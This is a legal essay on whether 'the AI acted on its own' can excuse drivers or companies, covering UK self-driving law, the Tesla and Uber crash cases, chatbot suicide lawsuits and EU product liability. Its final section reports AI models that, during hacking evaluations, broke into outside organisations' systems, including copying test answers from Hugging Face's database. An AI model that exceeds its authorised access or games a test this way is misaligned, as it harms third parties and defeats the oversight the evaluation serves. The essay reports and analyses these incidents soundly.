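The British government can authorize a vehicle only if it passes a self-driving test, which requires that the vehicle be designed to travel autonomously and be able to do so safely and legally. For "legally", the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires only "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

Unlike California's ban on autonomy claims, the British Act defines "autonomously". A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that is safe only while somebody watches the road therefore fails the test.

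Each authorization also specifies where and in what circumstances the car can drive itself. The government might authorize one model for motorways in dry weather and another for city streets. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain.

The authorization for some cars will assume that someone is available to take over. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge. While an authorized self-driving feature is on, the user-in-charge is in the vehicle and able to control it, but is not doing so. Other vehicles, such as a taxi carrying only passengers, can operate without a user-in-charge if the government authorizes them to.

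A user-in-charge commits no offense arising from the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light while she is reading a novel, she doesn't have to show that the mistake was unforeseeable or that she was paying attention. She is immune because the car was driving, so her defense rests almost entirely on the claim that the machine acted on its own.

The immunity has several exceptions:

- **Ignoring a request to take over.** The car may issue a "transition demand", which gives the user a set time to take control. The user is liable for what happens after that time runs out.
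- **Bad parking.** A user who chooses to walk away from an illegally parked car is liable for where it stands.
- **Unpaid tolls.** The user is liable if the car enters a toll road and nobody pays.
- **Tampering.** The user loses the immunity by deliberately interfering with the equipment so that the car drives itself outside its authorized limits, or by knowing that someone else has done so.

The immunity also does not cover the driver's "condition or qualifications". The Act still treats the user-in-charge as the driver for other purposes, so the immunity presumably does not protect them from a charge of drunk or unlicensed driving.

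The first exception will probably cause the most argument. If a car approaching roadworks issues a demand to take over while its user is asleep, the user may be guilty of any offense that follows. But the government must aim to ensure that people can notice the demand, that they have enough time to prepare, and that the car deals safely with a lack of response. If the car causes the offense by breaking the safety requirements for an unanswered demand, the user keeps the immunity.

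Users must prove that they were users-in-charge at the time and that the period for taking over had not ended. If they claim that the car failed to cope safely after an unanswered demand to take over, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

### What the company takes on

Every authorized vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. This entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The government must try to ensure that the company is reputable, competent and in good financial standing. A public register will record which company is responsible for which vehicle. If nobody in a vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator may also have to detect and deal with problems during the journey.

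If an authorized car runs a red light, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorization, rather than simply treating the company as the defendant in the driver's place. According to Ashfords, a law firm, sanctions for violations can also include fines and notices that require a company to comply or provide redress. Compensation is covered separately by an earlier act, from 2018, which made insurers responsible for compensating people injured in accidents involving automated vehicles, according to Shoosmiths, another law firm.

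The most serious offenses for companies concern what they tell the government about safety. It is a crime to provide false or misleading safety information or to withhold information the rules require. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or fourteen if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

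For example, a manufacturer's tests might show that its car often fails to recognize motorcycles at dusk. If the manufacturer leaves this out of a required safety report and the car later kills a motorcyclist at dusk, it could face the more serious charge. It could not avoid liability just by showing that no human intended the car to hit anyone, or even that no manager knew the report was incomplete. It would have to prove that it had taken all reasonable precautions to avoid the omission, or that the omission no longer had a significant effect on the risk. Prosecutors therefore largely avoid the difficulty of proving that someone in the company had a guilty mind, because they need to examine the company's paperwork rather than why the car hit the motorcyclist.

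Nobody can use the immunity yet, because the government cannot authorize any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. It published a draft for consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on June 17, 2026. By law, the principles must aim for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The law firm CMS expects the whole scheme to be in place in the second half of 2027. The length of the transition period could matter a great deal to drivers, and the Department for Transport was still asking for evidence about transition demands in December 2025.

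### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to watch the road. The engineering body SAE classes it as Level 2, a category of driver assistance. It would not pass Britain's self-driving test, so a British driver using it would have no immunity.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator to override the system's 45 mph limit, and the dashboard warned that the cruise control would not brake. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

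The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, alleging three main defects in the design:

- Drivers could use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The manual said its steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road.
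- Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. It had given McGee 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. He would often pull over, put the car in park and back into drive, and carry on with Autopilot.
- The automatic brakes did not respond to obstacles outside the car's lane, such as the parked SUV.

Like Workday, Tesla blamed the human, arguing that McGee had been in control and was the only cause of the crash. It did not argue that Autopilot had acted on its own, so a ban like California's would not have hindered its defense.

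McGee's statements supported Tesla. He told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking," and later accepted that stopping at the sign was his job and not the car's. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom refused to treat McGee as the only cause. Her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) explains that an injury can have several proximate causes. The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent and that Tesla could have foreseen this. Bloom also thought the name "Autopilot" might confuse drivers. Tesla's surveys had found that a significant number of consumers thought it meant the car could drive itself.

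In August 2025, a jury found that both the defect and McGee's negligence had caused the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jurors assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages came to about $42 million. The jurors added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. The plaintiffs had earlier offered to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

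Tesla avoided about two-thirds of the compensatory damages by blaming the driver, but this did not protect it from the much larger punitive award. A company whose product encourages drivers to stop watching the road can be liable even if a jury finds the driver mostly at fault.

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that the verdict would discourage manufacturers from adding safety features. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that Bloom had refused, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, was pending in July 2026, when business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

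Tesla's strongest arguments on appeal may concern the punitive damages. Tesla says Florida law allows such damages only for a disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter", and that a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against it in 2025 on very similar evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that punishing Tesla makes little sense when the driver was mainly responsible. But overturning the punitive damages would not establish that McGee was the only cause. Tesla would still owe $42 million unless it also overturned the finding of liability or reduced the compensatory damages.

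### Rafaela Vasquez and Kevin Aziz Riad

Two US criminal cases went worse for the human and better for the company. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, with Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) calls this the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car.

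The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and relied on Vasquez to intervene. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before impact and began to steer away 0.02 seconds before it.

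Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, saying she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a different phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had already declined to charge Uber.

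The other defendant, Kevin Aziz Riad, was a limousine driver. On December 29, 2019, he was using Autopilot in his Tesla when it left a freeway at 74 mph, ran a red light in Gardena, California, and hit another car, killing two people. Los Angeles prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the US to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in a car with a partially automated driving system.

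Riad first pleaded not guilty and later pleaded no contest, accepting the conviction without admitting guilt. He faced more than seven years in prison. In June 2023 a judge gave him two years of probation, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*. He also had to serve 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, among other penalties. That December, Fortune (2023) reported that he would pay $23,000 in restitution.

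Both cases ended in pleas, so neither produced a ruling on how far automation excuses a driver. But the pleas suggest that a driver who is supposed to be watching can't count on the machine's involvement to prevent a conviction. That involvement may help explain the light sentences, though it is impossible to tell how much. Vasquez's lawyer asked for only six months of unsupervised probation, partly because he thought Uber should share the blame, but she got far more.

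### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human similarly shields the technology and its makers from most of the legal and moral damage.

Vasquez's case fits this description in some ways. Uber decided to switch off the Volvo's emergency brakes and send one employee out alone, but only Vasquez was convicted. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not put safety first. Even so, the NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors.

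In other ways the description fits badly. Vasquez could control the car with a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and the NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been attentive. Her best argument is that nobody can stay alert while watching a machine that almost never fails. Green makes this argument in *Death By Uber 4*, pointing out that the vehicle had completed the test route 72 times without trouble. He considers the loss of vigilance inevitable and thinks naming Vasquez as the probable cause was a mistake.

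The NTSB accepted part of this. It described Vasquez's long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It also found that Uber had not done enough to prevent this complacency.

The main objection to applying Elish's idea to these drivers is that they had accepted a duty to watch. Uber paid Vasquez to do it, and the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". McGee understood that he was responsible even with Autopilot on, and he had his foot on the accelerator. If courts excused drivers who stop watching, others would have less reason to watch, which would expose pedestrians to a risk they never agreed to take.

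This is a good reason to hold the drivers responsible, but it doesn't excuse the companies. A company that relies on a human to catch its system's mistakes should ask whether humans can do that for hours at a time. If it knows they can't, or has records of one driver failing 23 times, its reliance on them looks careless. The same question applies to Tesla in Riad's case. Six months after his sentencing, Tesla was recalling more than two million vehicles to fix what Fortune described as a defective system for ensuring that drivers pay attention.

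The jury in *Benavides* could hold both the driver and the company responsible because civil courts, unlike criminal courts, can divide fault by percentage. Prosecutors can charge a company as well as its employee, but they have to prove each crime separately, and it is much easier to prove that a driver was looking at a phone than that a company's safety culture was criminal. The moral crumple zone therefore seems to be a greater danger in criminal law than in civil law.

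### Conditions for the British exception

The British Act avoids much of this problem by barring the authorization of any car that needs constant watching. It accepts the claim that the machine was in control only under three conditions, which the cars in Tempe and Key Largo did not meet.

First, the government must have approved the car in advance. A driver who lets go of the wheel is then relying on an official assessment rather than advertising. Arizona had no comparable check in 2018. After Herzberg's death, the NTSB recommended that the state require developers to apply for permission to test and to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators.

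Approval is useful only if drivers know which cars have it. From January 7, 2027, new British regulations will restrict how companies market automated vehicles. In *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, Simmons & Simmons interprets them as an attempt to clearly distinguish cars that drive themselves from cars that only assist a driver. That distinction might prevent some of the confusion Bloom saw in the word "Autopilot".

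The car must also have a defined operating domain. Tesla's manual described one, but its software did not enforce it. Under the British Act, users whose car drives itself outside the domain lose their immunity only if they deliberately tampered with the system or knew that someone else had. If an authorized motorway system wrongly switches itself on in a country lane, the user should still be immune, and the company will have to explain the failure to the government.

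Finally, a named company must take over responsibility for the car's safety. A British driver who blames the car is in effect blaming a company on a public register, and an insurer can compensate the victim. The driver's immunity therefore doesn't create the liability gap that makes other autonomy claims troubling.

Drivers will still need evidence that the car was driving, and much of it will probably be in the company's records. The Act lets the government require companies to collect and share data, but regulations will set the details. The last few seconds before a crash could be especially contentious. In McGee's car, Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact, too late for even a careful driver to do much. If an authorized British car did the same, its driver would no longer be a user-in-charge when the crash happened. The Act still extends the immunity to the results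 of what the car did earlier, unless the driver's own conduct after the handover fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

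## Defective products: chatbot injury suits and the European Union's directive

The jury in *Benavides* held Tesla liable because Autopilot had a defect that helped cause the crash. It did not have to decide whether Autopilot or the driver was in control of the car. Product liability plaintiffs generally have to show that the product was unreasonably dangerous, and it matters much less who decided what the product did, so a manufacturer that blames its AI's unpredictable behavior may be describing the defect.

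### Design defects and missing warnings

A product has a design defect if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous, even when the manufacturer builds every unit as planned. A ladder that tips over whenever somebody stands on the top rung has a design defect. California courts use two tests. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, a design is defective if it caused the injury and the manufacturer can't prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. Neither test requires the plaintiff to show that the manufacturer was careless, but the plaintiff must have been using the product in a way the manufacturer could have foreseen.

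A well-designed product can still be defective if the seller fails to warn people about its risks. In California, strict liability for failure to warn covers only risks that the manufacturer knew about or could have discovered from the science of the time. An AI developer might therefore argue that nobody knew its model could behave as it did. This argument is close to saying that the system acted on its own, but it doesn't defeat a claim that the design was defective, and most plaintiffs will allege both a design defect and a failure to warn.

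Plaintiffs first have to persuade a court that AI software is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, says it is unclear whether language models are products, because courts have typically viewed software as a service. Someone injured by a service usually has to prove negligence.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character A.I., an app for chatting with AI characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, talking mostly to chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. He spent more time alone and quit the basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the chatbots.

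Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide whether they could support a lawsuit. She let nearly all the claims proceed.

The defendants argued that the app was a service. Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. One court had refused to do so when a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a plaintiff alleged that it had distracted a driver. Conway therefore allowed claims about defects in the app, but not about "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had alleged several defects of the first kind:

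- The app did not confirm users' ages.
- It gave users no way to report problems.
- Users could not exclude indecent content.
- The chatbots imitated human mannerisms, such as stuttering and pausing to type.

Garcia also complained about what the chatbots had said to her son. Conway reasoned that these conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

Her distinction is harder to apply to a language model than to a video game. Writers produce a game's dialogue, so a court can set the story aside and look at the software. But a language model's training shapes both how it talks and what it says. If a chatbot tends to play along with a suicidal user, a plaintiff will argue that this tendency is part of the design, and the developer will argue that each reply is expression.

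Conway also found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged negligence. By releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Garcia alleged that they knew of the dangers, partly because Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a language model's text. The negligence claim did not require the defendants to have foreseen the particular messages Sewell received.

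Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, a version of the claim that someone else was the operator. Conway rejected this argument for the time being because Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model and supplied the computing power the app depended on.

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech that users had a right to receive. Conway was not prepared to call it speech at that stage. She quoted Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company delegates decisions about what to remove from a website to a language model. This gave the defendants a good reason not to say that the chatbots had acted on their own, because the more independent the output was, the harder it would be to find human expression in it.

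Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reported on January 7, 2026, that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle lawsuits over injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective, and Conway's distinction between design and expression remains one trial judge's preliminary view.

### Raine v. OpenAI

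Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. He had begun using ChatGPT for homework and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed in San Francisco on August 26, includes claims for design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The Raines are also suing for wrongful death and unfair competition, and on behalf of Adam's estate.

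The Raines' lawyers tried to rule out an autonomy claim from the start. The complaint, as quoted in the Daily Journal, describes Adam's death as "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" and blames deliberate design choices. It also alleges that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever he expressed, according to Courthouse News. The Raines don't need these allegations for their strict liability claims, since a glitch can also be a defect. But the allegations should help them prove negligence, which requires showing that the harm was foreseeable.

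OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. ThePrint reported that Adam had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. Its terms of use require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibit queries about self-harm. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* also lists comparative fault and Section 230 among OpenAI's defenses.

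On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raines' lawsuit with eleven others against OpenAI. The Raines objected, and OpenAI supported the move. His order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused all twelve until a trial judge took over the group. Lawyers for several of the other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's humanlike manner, its memory of personal details and its tendency to affirm users' emotions.

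Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reported on December 1 that families were still trying to establish whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT was defective.

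### Substitutes for the autonomy claim

None of these defendants seems to have argued outright that its chatbot acted on its own. No such argument appears in Conway's ruling or in the news reports on OpenAI's answer. Making it to a jury in a product liability case would be risky, because a chatbot that its maker can't control sounds defective. But the defendants have made other arguments that could have a similar effect.

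One argument is that a chatbot's output is expression and not part of a product. Nobody at Character Technologies wrote the messages that Sewell received. If a court rules that product liability does not cover those messages because they are words, and that the company is not liable in negligence because no employee chose them, Garcia has nobody left to sue. The company would escape liability because its software's output was unscripted, without having to claim that the software acted autonomously.

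Blaming the user's misuse resembles a superseding cause defense. In California, misuse is a complete defense to strict product liability only if the manufacturer proves that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and should therefore be treated as the only cause. The unforeseeable event in this defense is the user's act, whereas in a claim that the AI acted on its own, it is the AI's act.

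OpenAI may find misuse difficult to prove because a company that prohibits queries about self-harm has evidently foreseen that some users will make them. The 100 referrals to outside help suggest that OpenAI tried to make ChatGPT safe, but the Raines can reply that the software detected the danger more than 100 times and the conversations still continued.

OpenAI could also argue that Adam's own decision broke the chain of causation, though the reports do not mention a superseding cause defense by name. Courts have often been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide. Conway noted that a defendant in Florida is liable only if it had a legal duty to the person who died, but she found that the app had created a risk that gave rise to such a duty. If suicide is one of the harms that make a chatbot's design dangerous, it is hard to treat a user's suicide as an unrelated later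 event.

Even foreseeable misuse can reduce what a company pays, because a jury can assign the user a share of the fault, as the *Benavides* jury did with the driver. Under California's section 1714.46, OpenAI can probably still argue misuse, causation and comparative fault.

In all of these lawsuits, the plaintiffs blame something that humans did, such as leaving out age checks or training a chatbot to be agreeable. Staff of California's Assembly privacy committee expect that AI tools will eventually do things that are not "traceable to a human design choice". Plaintiffs could then struggle to identify the defective part of the design. They could still argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer expects, because that test doesn't require them to explain what went wrong inside the product.

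### The ban that the European Parliament proposed

The European Parliament wanted to bar claims that an AI system had acted on its own, five years before California barred them. Its October 2020 resolution rejected legal personality for AI and included a draft liability regulation with separate rules for high-risk systems and for all others.

The operator of a high-risk system would have been strictly liable, even if it proved that it had been careful or argued that the harm came from the system's autonomous activity. The operator of any other system could have avoided liability by proving that it was not at fault, for instance because it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the updates, but not by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. The rule for these other systems resembles California's section 1714.46, except that California requires the plaintiff to prove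 carelessness.

The resolution was only a request, since the European Commission drafts EU legislation. The Commission's own proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, contained no such ban. It would have helped victims prove negligence under national law, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

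Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving AI liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in your house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI safety. But that act is mostly about preventing harm and does not itself entitle victims to compensation.

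Van Sparrentak also wants liability rules to cover the testing and development of AI. Product liability generally starts only when a company puts a product on the market or into service, so it could easily fail to cover an attack by an unreleased experimental model. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over harm during testing.

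### The 2024 Product Liability Directive

The EU did finish a different reform in 2024, when it updated the common rules on defective products it has had since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Directive 2024/2853 covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes claims that an AI system acted on its own much less useful, though it does not ban them.

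Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product under the European Union's directive. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that anyone who sells an app or an AI tool commercially will be liable for the damage it does even if they were not at fault, just as the maker of a kettle already is. Januschewsky, an Austrian communications specialist who builds his own software with an AI coding assistant and is about to release an app, thinks the directive matters more to small software firms than the AI Act does. Presumably a firm like his couldn't escape liability by saying that an AI wrote the faulty code.

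Under the directive, a product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. It thus treats the capacity for unexpected behavior as something the manufacturer built, which is nearly the opposite of claiming that the system acted on its own.

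Manufacturers are also responsible for longer than before. Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect had probably not existed when it put the product on the market. That defense suits software poorly because developers keep changing their software. Under the new rules, as Januschewsky notes, a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as it controls the software. A developer that runs its model on its own servers always has that control.

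The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but courts must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.

If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the injured person may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

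The Law Commission describes a household cleaning robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. Precautions that might protect its makers in an English negligence claim are no defense under the directive. Such a robot is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court might well call the injury an obvious malfunction. The makers would be at a disadvantage because they would have to rebut a presumption without knowing what went wrong.

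A chatbot is a harder case because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court heard a claim from a reader who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer could cite this ruling if its model gives dangerous medical advice. The user would reply, as Garcia did, that the defect lay in the software that produced the advice. The user probably has the better argument, because the newspaper only printed what a columnist wrote, but no court has yet decided the point under the new directive.

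EU countries must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and at least one will be late. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, although consultation on a draft had ended in November. A person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until a national law implements it, so someone injured by AI software in Austria may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

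### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This development risk defense could bring back a form of the autonomy claim, because an AI developer might argue that no existing test could have revealed what its model would do.

The EU's highest court decided in 1997, under the old rules, that the standard for the defense is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of industry practice. A developer therefore can't rely on its own ignorance or on the fact that its competitors did no better.

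The developer also has to show that the defect was undiscoverable, which is different from showing that the output was unpredictable. Suppose a chatbot persuades a diabetic user to stop taking insulin. Nobody could have predicted the exact conversation, but if the defect is a tendency to agree with users who want to stop treatment, the developer could have found it by running a few thousand test conversations. As with foreseeability in negligence, the outcome depends largely on how generally the court describes what went wrong. The general description seems more natural here because a defect is a property of the product, not a single event.

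The defense would work best for a new kind of failure. A model might develop a dangerous behavior that appears only after months of use by millions of people, and that researchers had never seen and had no way to detect. Its developer could then avoid paying the first victims because nobody could have anticipated what the AI did. This is in substance a claim that the AI acted on its own, and EU law accepts it.

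The defense would not stay available for long. Under the new directive, the test is the state of scientific knowledge throughout the period in which the manufacturer controls the product, not just on the day of release. Once the first injuries come to light, the defect is discoverable, and a developer that leaves the model running unchanged will struggle to use the defense against later victims. The defense therefore gives developers a reason to fix problems quickly but leaves the earliest victims without compensation. National legislators can, within limits, exclude it.

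A developer that doesn't understand its own model would also struggle to use the defense. It must first identify the defect and then prove that science could not have found it earlier. The makers of the household robot could not do this, because they don't know why the robot injured the child.

### Losses outside the directive

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim used the property exclusively for professional purposes. It covers lost data too, but not if the victim used the data even partly for professional purposes. People no longer have to bear the first €500 themselves when a product damages their property.

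The directive does not cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures somebody, but not if it loses the customer's money. The article contrasts this with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability under the directive either.

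The directive would therefore not cover most of the disputes in which companies have blamed their software or distanced themselves from it. Jake Moffatt lost the price difference on two plane tickets, Derek Mobley lost job opportunities, and Quoine's customers lost bitcoin. Only human beings can claim compensation under the directive, so Hugging Face could not use it even if OpenAI's agents had destroyed its servers.

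## AI models that broke into other companies' systems: criminal law

The attack on Hugging Face also raises the question of whether anyone committed a crime. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's database to copy the answers to a test, apparently without anyone telling them to. If an OpenAI employee had done this, prosecutors would have had a simple case. The main US hacking statute requires intent, so the claim that an AI system acted on its own could be a strong defense to a criminal charge, even though it would achieve little in most civil lawsuits.

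### What the companies disclosed

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had breached some of its systems. The company did not yet know which model was responsible, according to the software developer Willison (2026). OpenAI came forward five days later, and by early October four of the largest US AI developers had disclosed intrusions.

- **OpenAI and Hugging Face.** OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, took the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and the models "hyperfocused" on the test.
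- **Anthropic and three unnamed organizations.** On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported intrusions by three Claude models, the earliest in April. Anthropic thought they were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in the test setup than in the models.
- **Meta and one company.** Meta disclosed its incident on August 5, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026). It later blamed a "misconfiguration".
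- **Google and three companies.** In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered the companies' systems in May, during a test run by an outside firm. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reported that Gemini apparently took no information. Google had known since late July but felt that it did not have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).
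- **OpenAI and the Australian government.** OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologized for unauthorized access to government websites in June. The models had entered a Medicare data portal but not individuals' medical records, as Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, explain. On October 2, OpenAI disclosed an intrusion at another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

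Most of these details come from the companies, which have an interest in calling the intrusions accidents. But nothing made public so far suggests that anyone told a model to enter an outside organization's systems.

### Access, authorization and intent

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. Under its most relevant provision, a person commits a crime by intentionally accessing a "protected" computer without authorization and thereby obtaining information from it. Practically any computer connected to the internet is protected. This can include a server in Australia, if its use affects US commerce or communications.

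Prosecutors should have little difficulty proving the access element. The Act applies to companies as well as individuals, and judges have long treated a computer program as a tool of whoever runs it. On that view, OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's database through its models, much as Air Canada made a false statement through its chatbot.

Lack of authorization is also easy to show in the Hugging Face case. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who misused a database had not violated the Act, because he was allowed into that part of the computer. Nobody had allowed OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's production database. Lack of authorization would be harder to prove if an agent had only copied web pages that anyone could open. A federal appeals court indicated in 2022 that such copying probably does not violate the Act.

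Intent is the main obstacle to criminal liability. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that hacking law assumes a human meant to break in. In 1986, Congress replaced the word "knowingly" in this offense with "intentionally". The Senate committee responsible wanted the law to cover people who clearly meant to enter someone else's files, but not those who did so by accident.

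OpenAI's staff did intend the models to attack, but only a test. For some crimes, the law transfers intent from one victim to another, so a gunman who aims at one man and kills another is still a murderer. That rule probably wouldn't help prosecutors here, because attacking your own test machines is legal and so there is no criminal intent to transfer.

Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, what made it unauthorized, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic could say that it did not know this. Neither it nor Irregular, the firm running the tests, realized until July that the test machines could reach the internet.

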